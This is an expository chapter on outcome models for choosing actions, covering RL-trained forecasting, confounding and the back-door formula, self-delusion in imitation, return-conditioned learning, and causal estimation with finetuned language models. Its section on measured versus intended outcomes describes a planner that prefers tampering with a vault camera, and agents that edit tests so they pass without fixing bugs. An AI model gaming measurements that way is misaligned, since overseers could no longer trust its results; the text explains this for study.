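A calibrated probability would help show whether an option is likely to succeed at all, which comparisons leave open. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to give such probabilities for real events. The questions came from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The model read each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, reasoned about it, and gave a probability *p*. Its reward was the negative *Brier score*, $-(p-y)^2$, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

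This reward favours honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30. On a single question, though, the overconfident forecast has the lower penalty whenever the event happens. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome.

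The training method can undo the benefit of the Brier score. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several forecasts for each question, subtracts the average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. The division gives small differences between forecasts as much weight as a very large error, so training barely penalizes rare, confident mistakes. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme.

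Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 real questions and about 100,000 automatically generated ones. The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because repeating questions taught it the answers. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was resolved. A question like "Will this happen before June?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a test set of resolved questions could reveal answers. The researchers therefore kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also used another language model to find and remove questions whose headlines contained later news.

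| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model was slightly more accurate than o1, then a leading model, and much better calibrated. Its improvement over always forecasting 50% was about 60% as large as the market's. In a simulation with one contract per question, betting on its forecasts made $52 on $433 of bets, while betting on o1's made $39. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The model had no detectable advantage over the market when the market was confident.

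The model could only use the headlines it was given, so, as *FutureWorld* (2026) points out, it was not trained to search for information. *FutureWorld* provides an environment where agents look for evidence themselves and receive a reward once the event's outcome is known.

### Choosing actions or judging progress

Many plans consist of hundreds of small actions with a result only at the end. A language model can choose each action itself, as a *policy*, or it can judge progress while another agent learns to act. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) compared these two approaches in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, without finetuning the language models. In the second approach, a language model chose which of two moments from an agent's attempts showed more progress. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley–Terry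 loss, then trained a separate agent to maximise the reward model's output.

The indirect approach did much better than the direct approach in Wordle (a word-guessing game), NetHack (a long dungeon game) and MetaWorld (control of a robot arm). The two tied on MiniWob-Hard, a set of short web tasks in which the actions are close to ordinary language. The direct approach used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the open ones the indirect approach used to judge progress.

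One likely reason is that recognising progress takes less knowledge than producing it. A model can recognise that a robot arm is closer to a drawer without being able to identify the motor commands that moved it there. The models did fairly poorly when asked to tell the real next observation or action from a random one. On MiniWob-Hard, asking the language model to rate progress from 0 to 5 worked nearly as well as asking it for comparisons, but on NetHack it worked much worse.

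The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the indirect approach trained an agent in each environment and GPT-4o had no such training. Klissarov and colleagues also tried finetuning a language model as the policy and found that learning from the reward model was much more efficient for similar amounts of computation and experience. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at acting, so the gap may now be smaller.

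Direct finetuning can still work better when only success on a single task matters. In one robot task, the reward from an untuned model led to only 15% success. Finetuning on about 100 captioned images the model that judges progress raised the success rate considerably and barely affected that model's other abilities. Finetuning a model to copy expert actions could reach a higher success rate, but it erased most of what the model had learned before.

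## Why a good predictor can misjudge what an action causes

People usually choose an action for a reason, and that reason may also affect the result. An outcome model trained on records of such choices can therefore predict their results as accurately as possible and still mislead someone who uses it to choose an action.

### The worse action with the better record

Suppose a software company deals with faults in two ways. Action *a* is a quick patch, and action *b* is a rewrite of the affected code. Half of the faults are easy and half are hard. The engineers can tell which is which, and they patch 90% of the easy faults but only 10% of the hard ones. These are the results for 1,000 faults:

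| | Patch (*a*) | Rewrite (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 360 of 450 fixed (80%) | 45 of 50 fixed (90%) |
| Hard faults | 10 of 50 fixed (20%) | 135 of 450 fixed (30%) |
| All faults | 370 of 500 fixed (74%) | 180 of 500 fixed (36%) |

The rewrite works better on both kinds of fault, but the patch has the better overall record because the engineers mostly use it on easy faults. An outcome model that sees only the action would give the patch 0.74 and the rewrite 0.36, and both scores are perfectly calibrated on these records. But patching every fault would fix 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half, or 50% overall, while rewriting every time would fix 60%. The engineers were already fixing 55%, so following the scores would lower the fix rate.

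The 0.74 is an ordinary conditional probability, p(success | *a*), for *observed* actions, which people chose for their own reasons. The 0.5 is an *interventional probability*, p(success | do(*a*)), for an *imposed* action, taken whatever the case is like. The two differ here because difficulty is a *confounder*, meaning that it influences both which action the engineers choose and whether the fault gets fixed.

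A *causal graph* shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this example, arrows run from difficulty to action, from difficulty to success, and from action to success. Imposing an action removes the arrow from difficulty to action but not the other two. If that arrow stays, the action is linked to success both by its real effect and by a "back door" path through difficulty.

If *w* is the confounder and *y* the outcome, the two probabilities are

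$$p(y \mid a) = \sum_w p(w \mid a)\, p(y \mid a, w)$$

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_w p(w)\, p(y \mid a, w)$$

The second is the *back-door formula*. It differs from the first only in how much weight it gives to each kind of case:

| | Observed | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Rewrite | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 |

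Cho expresses the difference as a factor, $p(a \mid w)/p(a)$. For the patch, this factor is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 on easy faults and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 on hard ones, so easy faults get nine times the weight of hard ones in the observed figure.

Using the formula requires knowing the direction of the arrows in the causal graph, and the records alone may not be enough to determine it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer whose use of a sprinkler depends on the season. Seeing the sprinkler run for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and therefore about rain and slippery pavements, but turning it on for ten minutes is not. A graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit the same observations equally well, and only outside knowledge rules it out.

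### Good predictions after a bad decision

Checking whether the model still predicts well once people use it can sometimes catch such mistakes. In the software example, the company would expect 74% of its patches to succeed and would find that only 50% did.

Using an accurate predictor to choose actions doesn't always lead to good decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with a good forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

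As a made-up example, suppose the two groups are equally large, and 70% of slow-tumour patients and 50% of fast-tumour patients survive with treatment. Without treatment, only 25% of fast-tumour patients survive. The new policy lowers overall survival from 60% to 47.5%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.73 because the patients with bad forecasts now do even worse. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

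Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that when everybody previously got the same treatment, as here, a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it is useless for their decisions. Its predictions can stay right for every group only if the new policy didn't change anyone's chances of the outcome.

### Letting the scorer see the reason

The outcome model ranks the actions correctly if it accounts for how hard each fault is. It then compares 0.8 with 0.9 for easy faults and 0.2 with 0.3 for hard ones, and the rewrite scores higher in both cases. Language models have an advantage as scorers here because they can take a whole fault report as input instead of a few recorded variables.

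Partial information may not be enough, however. Suppose each report includes a note on difficulty that is right 95% of the time, while the engineers know the true difficulty. For faults marked "easy", the observed success rate is 80% for patches and 71% for rewrites. For faults marked "hard", the rates are 39% and 30%. The patch still looks better because the engineers' choice depends on the true difficulty even when the note is wrong. In this example, the note has to be right about 98% of the time before the rewrite looks better.

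The records must also include both actions for each kind of case, which is called *positivity*. If the engineers had never rewritten the code for an easy fault, any score for rewriting it would be a guess. This condition is hard to meet with text because almost every sequence is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that a reward model can still generalise if a limited set of features determines how people rate a response and the data contain every combination of those features.

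They point out that preference data often fail on both counts, because the same people write the prompts and rate the responses. Medical experts, for instance, ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may like such answers more than other users would. A reward model trained without information about who is asking could learn to score jargon highly for everyone.

One experiment used a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The helpfulness raters saw only ordinary requests, and the harmlessness raters saw only attempts to get harmful answers. The reward models were given each rater's objective. But when the researchers swapped the prompts, so that a model scored the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests, for example, all three model designs were right less than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy improved when the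 training data mixed the two kinds of prompt.

### When there is no hidden confounder

This error doesn't arise when an answer can be checked. Whether a solution to the kennel problem is correct depends only on the problem and the solution, and the outcome model takes both as input. A strong student may be more likely than a weak one to write a certain solution, but 147 kilograms is right whoever writes it. The observed and interventional probabilities are therefore the same.

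They are also the same when the choice of sequence depended only on the scorer's input and chance. The usual training recipe meets this condition because a generator samples a solution at random based on the prompt, so nothing outside the prompt can influence both the solution and the outcome. For a given prompt, sampling works like a randomised trial, even if the outcome depends on hidden facts, such as the mood of a customer who receives a generated email.

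The protection disappears if a person picks which samples to use, or if the generator had information that the scorer lacks. It is weaker when researchers pool data from several generators, because a stronger generator may have a recognisable style. Records of human decisions don't have this protection. For example, the results reported in research papers depend on how much work researchers put into each method, and they may work hardest on the kind of idea they favour.

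A scorer can still be unreliable on unfamiliar text after the confounder is removed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with responses that already had ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated the preferred response from these ratings, giving instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, so no hidden rater could affect the labels. They then varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data and tested the reward models on new responses, including some where the correlation was negative.

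| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. More varied data could fix this kind of error, but more data of the same kind would not fix the company's ranking of patches and rewrites.

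### When a model takes its own action as evidence

An agent can run into the same problem with its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model then trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

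In these records, every opened box contains the prize, so p(prize | box 1) and p(prize | box 2) are both 1. As predictions about the expert, they are correct. But if the model has to choose a box itself, it can only choose at random, and the back-door formula gives

$$p(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The model still predicts a prize with certainty, because it treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. An outcome model trained on the same records would give both boxes a score of 1, so its scores wouldn't help in choosing between them.

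With repeated choices, the delusion can reinforce itself. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that isn't told which machine is best imitates the expert and updates its estimate after each play. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts its own play as a choice by the expert, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. Together, the two updates double the odds that machine 3 is the best, even though it lost.

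Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each way of updating. The model that treated its plays as evidence settled on the best machine in one run and on a wrong one in the other two. The model that treated its plays as interventions, and learned only from the payouts, found the best machine in all three.

Language models can make this mistake in ordinary text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text, and in the training data a person who named an author usually knew the name. The model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were the author.

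Training a model on the results of its own actions helps it predict what those actions cause. A larger model or more data from the same experts wouldn't help, because the predictions about the experts are already right. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches never changed, while the other five were random in each game and known only to the expert players. A small model trained on the experts' games was far too confident that its own settings would open the lock. Finetuning it on its own attempts reduced the divergence between its predictions and the true results from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still didn't know the five random positions, so it opened the lock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3%).

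The delusion is also weaker when the situation reveals what the expert knew. If the boxes were glass, the model could see the prize too, and imitating the expert would work.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which the hidden factor is the skill of the player who takes the later actions. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who pick at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because they usually pick a heart in a later round. A model trained on their games would correctly predict that a heart is the better start for such players, but a player who can keep picking diamonds should start with a diamond.

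The score for an early action is therefore based on the rest of the trajectory going as it did in the training data. For a software agent, a first step that needs careful follow-up could get a low score because weak agents tried it and failed. Repeatedly training the model on its own successes gradually corrects this. If a model learns from the winning games of the random players, it starts with a diamond a third of the time and always follows a first diamond with two more. With each further round of training on its own winning games, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises, first to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

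### Good decisions and good luck

Some agents reverse what an outcome model does and predict an action from the desired result. In *return-conditioned learning*, a model trains on past trajectories to predict each action from the situation and the *return*, the total reward the trajectory went on to earn. To act, it takes the action it predicts for the current situation and a high target return. Scoring sequences by p(sequence | success) uses the same idea, and both methods can favor actions that succeeded only by luck.

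Suppose one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 50. The first action averages only 10. But every past trajectory with a reward of 100 included the first action, so a model given a target of 100 always chooses it.

A more modest target doesn't always solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If past agents chose the three actions equally often, a third of the trajectories that earned exactly 1 took this gamble. A model given a target of 1 therefore takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would only make the model match these proportions more closely.

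Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model can reliably reach a target only if reaching it depends on the agent's actions and not on chance. In a game without chance, repeating the actions that once earned a return will earn it again. For games with chance, they propose grouping trajectories by what the agent did and replacing each return with the group's average. The gamble in the first example would then count as 10 whether it won or lost. They compare this method, called ESPER, with ordinary return-conditioning and with CQL, a standard method that estimates the average value of each action. The best possible average score is 1 in every task.

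| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which ordinary return-conditioning is safe. The target return has to occur often enough in the data, the environment has to be nearly free of chance after the start, and the target has to go down by each reward already received. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

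$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance of a surprise at any step, $\alpha$ is the share of past trajectories that reached the target, and *H* is the number of steps. Take a task with 10 steps that each pay at most 1, where a tenth of the trajectories reached the target. With a 0.1% chance of a surprise, the shortfall is at most 1.2. With a 1% chance, the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is only 10.

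Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but past agents took the good action in only 10% of cases. Each action then accounts for half of all successes, so a model conditioned on success picks each one half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. If there is no hidden confounder, an outcome model trained on the same data would score the actions at 0.9 and 0.1 and always pick the good one, succeeding 90% of the time.

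Long tasks can be hard to learn even when chance plays no part. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the model needs about $10^{H/2}$ trajectories to learn the right first action in a task of $H$ steps, or ten billion for 20 steps. They conclude that the method alone is unlikely to be a general solution. Researchers still build on it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how it can handle several objectives at once, with a target return for each.

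An outcome model that scores a plan before it is carried out averages over chance events, as it should. If the target outcome is earning at least 50, the gamble scores 0.1 and the safe action scores 1, but the gamble would score higher if the target were 100. A finished trajectory also includes the results of the chance events, so a model that scores it should give a winning gamble a score near 1. That score is right for choosing which finished result to keep, but not for deciding which strategy to use again.

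### The measured outcome and the intended one

Even an exact interventional probability leads to bad choices if it is for the wrong outcome. Training data contain measurements, such as test results or ratings, and an action can improve a measurement without improving what the measurement is supposed to reflect.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted view looks good, and a search program picks the sequence with the best-looking result. Some sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or tamper with the camera. If real protection has a 95% chance of producing a view of a safe diamond and tampering has a 99% chance, the program picks tampering. The model's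 causal prediction is correct, because tampering does cause the camera to show a diamond.

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a sequence, just as it is more likely to contain a rare scoring error. Software agents face a simpler version of the problem, since an agent that can edit the tests may be able to make them pass without fixing the bug.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

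They would rather extract the information the model already has. To predict that a tampered-with camera will show a diamond, a model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. One could train an added component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two reporters would fit these cases equally well. One reports the model's information about the diamond, while the other reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and those cases can't be in the training data because nobody can label them correctly. If people have mislabelled some of the simple cases, the second reporter even fits the data better.

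In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accept much of this argument, including that choosing actions by their predicted observations would probably require some access to the model's hidden knowledge. But they argue that a predictive model has other uses. They compare a language model to the camera predictor, with the process that collects its training text as the camera. Someone could ask the model to predict what a human researcher would write after working on a problem for a year, instead of asking it which action leads to the best-looking future.

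Hubinger and colleagues discuss limits of this approach. A user can give the model an observation, such as a camera view of a diamond, but not the fact that the diamond is there. The model also infers what could have led to whatever the user supplies. In their example, finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would imply that the treasure was already there yesterday. Similarly, a prompt that describes a successful project may lead the model to predict an easy problem or a lucky team instead of better work. The reply also doesn't make it safer to select plans by their predicted outcomes, which both papers consider risky.

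## Estimating causal effects with finetuned language models

The back-door formula averages an action's success rate over the different kinds of case, weighting each kind by how common it is. If the only confounder is whether a fault is easy or hard, this takes two multiplications and a sum. If the confounder is a whole fault report, nobody can list every possible report or say how common each one is. But a language model trained on fault reports can generate new ones in roughly the right proportions, so we can average the success rate over its samples instead.

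### Writing causes before effects

Im, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines*, turn this idea into a general method:

1. Draw the causal graph and write each record as a single string in causal order, with the confounder first, then the actions, then the outcome. A marker before each variable identifies it. If the graph allows several orders, choose one at random for each record.
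2. Train a language model on these strings by ordinary next-token prediction.
3. To estimate the effect of an action, let the model write a confounder from scratch, then insert the action in place of whatever the model would have written next. Record the probability it gives to the outcome.
4. Repeat this for many sampled confounders and average the probabilities.

With *S* sampled confounders, the estimate is

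$$p(y \mid \text{do}(a)) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_\theta(y \mid a, x^{(s)}), \qquad x^{(s)} \sim p_\theta(x)$$

where $p_\theta$ stands for the trained model's probabilities.

For the software company that patches or rewrites faulty code, the strings would look like "hard, rewrite, fixed", and a well-trained model would start half of them with "easy". If we insert "patch" after the difficulty, the model gives "fixed" a probability of 0.8 when the difficulty is "easy" and 0.2 when it is "hard". The average is 0.5, which is the correct interventional probability. This works because the model writes the difficulty before the patch appears. If the model instead sampled difficulties for records that already contained a patch, 90% would be "easy" and the average would be 0.74 again.

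One can also impose only the first few actions and have the same trained model generate the rest, or give it the start of a fault report to complete. Because the model generates from left to right, the method works only when the known or imposed part comes first. It also requires the complete causal graph and records of every variable in it.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) scored sequences of actions without attempting a causal estimate. Their system writes arguments by choosing a series of labelled moves, such as opening with an example. It chooses each move in light of the earlier ones, so they looked only for associations between moves and quality. Im and colleagues' approach could in principle account for this dependence, but the strings would have to include everything that influenced each choice.

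### Mazes and chess endgames

Im and colleagues first tested the method on problems with computable answers. In a 4 × 4 maze, the starting square influences both the moves and the final distance to the exit, so it is a confounder. They trained a small language model on 10,000 records, each containing a starting square, six moves and the remaining distance, but not the obstacles or the squares along the way. The model then estimated the effect of each of the 4,096 possible six-move paths. Its average error was slightly lower than with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that was given the position after every move, but it made more large errors. Errors grew in mazes with more dimensions and on longer paths, but most stayed within half a step.

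When the researchers imposed only the first four moves, the language model was still accurate and Q-learning was far off. But Q-learning estimates the outcome if the remaining moves are good ones, while the correct answer in this test was the outcome if those moves followed the habits in the records. Someone planning their own route would probably want Q-learning's estimate.

The chess test used endgames in which Black has a king and a rook against a lone king. The aim was to find which piece Black should move on the first two turns, on average across all 223,660 starting positions. According to a chess engine, moving the rook twice leaves an average of 17.3 moves to checkmate, while moving the king twice leaves 22.8. Im and colleagues trained models on three sets of 500,000 games. In one set, the piece Black moved was chosen at random, and in the other two, the positions of the kings influenced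 the choice.

All the estimates ranked moving the rook twice first, with errors between 0.6% and 14%. The random and non-random games gave similar estimates, which suggests the adjustment worked. But without an unadjusted estimate for comparison, it is hard to know how much confounding there was to remove. An ordinary neural network did about as well, but the language model could also generate starting positions. When only 1,000 real positions were available, adding generated ones brought the language model's estimates closer to those based on all the real positions.

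### The effect of a theorem on a paper's chances

In the third test, the confounder is text. Im and colleagues used 9,305 computer science papers and estimated how much the word "theorem" raises a paper's chance of acceptance at a conference, with the abstract as the confounder. Real decisions can't show what would have happened to the same paper without the word, so the researchers simulated them. The probability of acceptance was

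$$\sigma\big(0.25\,a + \beta\,(\pi(z) - 0.2)\big)$$

where *a* is 1 if the paper contains "theorem" and 0 if not, *z* records whether the title has a fashionable term such as "deep" or "neural", and $\pi(z)$ is the share of papers with that kind of title that contain "theorem". The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the confounding. When it is large, papers from the group with more theorems get accepted more often, whether or not they contain one themselves.

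The table shows the estimated increase in the probability of acceptance for papers that contain the word. Causal-BERT is an earlier method designed for text.

| Estimate | Low confounding | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| No adjustment | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Causal-BERT | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BERT, finetuned on the strings | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
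| GPT-2, finetuned on the strings | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 without pretraining | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Under high confounding, the unadjusted estimate was nearly six times the true effect, while the estimate from finetuned GPT-2 was close to it. The same model without pretraining estimated almost no effect at any level of confounding, presumably because a few thousand abstracts were too few to learn from. Under low confounding, the unadjusted estimate was the most accurate, so adjusting for the abstract increased the error.

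The match between 0.025 and 0.028 is probably partly luck. If about a fifth of the papers contain "theorem", as the 0.2 in the formula suggests, chance variation in the simulated decisions would give even an ideal method a standard error of roughly 0.01. In a separate comparison under high confounding, small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 gave 0.020, 0.038 and 0.021. These are all much better than 0.160, but the results don't improve steadily with model size.

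The test also does not meet the method's own condition that the records contain every variable, because fashionable titles are the real confounder and the model reads only the abstract. A simple classifier using GPT-2's representation of the abstract could identify such titles with 81% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of title. That accuracy was apparently enough here, but in the earlier example of patches and rewrites, a note about difficulty had to be right about 98% of the time before the better action got the higher score.

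*Integrating Unstructured Text into Causal Inference* (2026) offers some support from real data, where the effects of a single yes-or-no action estimated from text agreed with those estimated from tables of numbers. The text therefore contained much the same information as the tables, but both estimates could be wrong if the tables omitted a confounder.

### Weighting texts by their probability

Sometimes the action is the text itself. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, start with texts that are each paired with a numerical measure of a reader's response. They want to train a generator whose texts get better responses, so they need to estimate how readers would respond to texts from a generator that nobody has used yet.

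Their method, *causal preference optimisation*, weights each recorded response by how much more likely the new generator is to write that text. If $\pi_0$ is the process that produced the recorded texts, $\pi$ is the new generator and *R* is the response, the new generator's average response is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,R\right]$$

Suppose the old process wrote text A 80% of the time and text B 20% of the time, and the average response was 0.3 to A and 0.6 to B. The recorded average is 0.36. If a new generator writes A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, A gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and B gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is the average response the new generator would achieve.

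Real texts are much longer, and a text's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the new generator gives each token of a 100-token text a probability 5% higher than the old process did, the text's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A few texts can then dominate the average and make the estimate very noisy.

The *doubly robust* version reduces the noise with an outcome model $\hat r$ that predicts the response to any text:

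$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\big(R - \hat r(y)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the predicted response to the new generator's texts. The second corrects it using the outcome model's errors on the recorded texts. If the outcome model in the example predicts 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, the first term is 0.48 and the correction is 0.06, for a total of 0.54 again. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the outcome model is right. If the outcome model is good, the large weights also multiply only small errors.

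Lin and colleagues report that both versions improved large language models on such data, and that the doubly robust one remained effective under difficult confounding. But double robustness doesn't protect against a confounder that is missing from both the weights and the outcome model. If enthusiastic readers chose text B, its high responses may be due more to their enthusiasm than to the text. The old process must also have had some chance of producing every text that the new generator writes.

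Randomly assigning texts to readers removes the confounding from who reads what, and the experiment may not need to be large. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a method by Jin and Syrgkanis for comparing language models when people's choice of model is confounded. The method identifies the causal values using a small randomised experiment and a simulator, and uses historical records only to make the estimates more precise.

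### Subtracting a known confounder

Companies often have years of published text and reader responses, but rarely know how likely they were to publish each text. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows that training on such records can teach a model irrelevant patterns. For example, on a question-and-answer site about academic life, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. The likely reason is heavier traffic early in the week rather than better writing, because questions follow the same pattern and their scores rise and fall with the number of views.

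Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and finetuned a small model on the answers. About 13.7% of the model's replies to new questions then contained "Happy", close to the share of Monday answers in the data. After he trained the model with DPO to prefer higher-scoring answers, that share rose to 21.2%. The bias behind this increase was slight, with the Monday answer scoring higher in 52% of the pairs that had exactly one. The share of replies containing "Monday" rose only from 9.1% to 11.8%, so much of the increase in "Happy" came from replies without "Monday".

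Confounded records can still be useful. Upworthy, a news site, ran thousands of experiments that showed different headlines for the same story to different readers. Loghmani trained one scorer on pairs of headlines from these experiments. He trained another on the click rate of one random headline per experiment, as if the site had never run a comparison. On new pairs with a clear winner, the scorer trained on pairs had an AUROC of 0.82, and the one trained on single headlines had 0.74.

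Part of this gap may come from the amount of data, since the second scorer had only about a quarter as many headlines. But in another respect the comparison favours historical records, because the remaining headline was picked at random. In a real archive, an editor would have picked it, perhaps taking more care over stories that were going to be popular anyway.

The experiment also shows a problem with tuning on historical records. Loghmani penalised large weights to stop the second scorer from fitting quirks of the data. A penalty of 18,000 worked best on held-out historical records, but the scorer ranked the experimental pairs best with a penalty of 50,000. The held-out records had the same monthly swings in traffic as the training records, so learning those swings improved a scorer's results on the held-out records.

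Loghmani's correction, *DeconfoundLM*, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

$$\text{outcome} = g(\text{text}, \text{other features}) + h(\text{confounders}) + \text{noise}$$

The method estimates *h*, subtracts it from each recorded outcome, and trains the reward model on the difference. In Loghmani's example of holiday rentals, cheap listings get more bookings and may more often have "affordable" in the title. A model trained on raw bookings might suggest "affordable" for a luxury house. Subtracting the effect of price before training should prevent the model from attributing that effect to the word.

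Estimating the effect of price is a causal problem too, because expensive houses differ from cheap ones in many other ways. Loghmani uses an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the confounder but has no other connection to the outcome. A local tax change might qualify if it alters prices and affects bookings only through them.

He tested the method on sports headlines with simulated engagement scores. Each score was the headline's sentiment, from negative to positive, plus 0.1 times the story's popularity and some noise. Popularity was highest for stories about East Coast teams. In one version, popularity did not depend on sentiment. In the other, it also fell by 10.5 for each unit increase in sentiment, as if sad events drew larger crowds. A one-unit increase in sentiment then adds 1 to the score directly but comes with a 1.05 drop from lower popularity, so sentiment appears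 to lower the score by 0.05 per unit.

Loghmani trained generators by reinforcement learning on several reward models and had each write 3,000 headlines. Before this training, average sentiment was 0.476 and 613 headlines mentioned an East Coast team.

| Reward model trained on | Sentiment, unrelated | Sentiment, linked | East Coast mentions, unrelated | East Coast mentions, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
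| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 | 466 | 466 |
| Raw score | 0.727 | 0.493 | 1,190 | 1,119 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 | 499 | 808 |
| Score with the effect of popularity removed | 0.842 | 0.850 | 531 | 490 |

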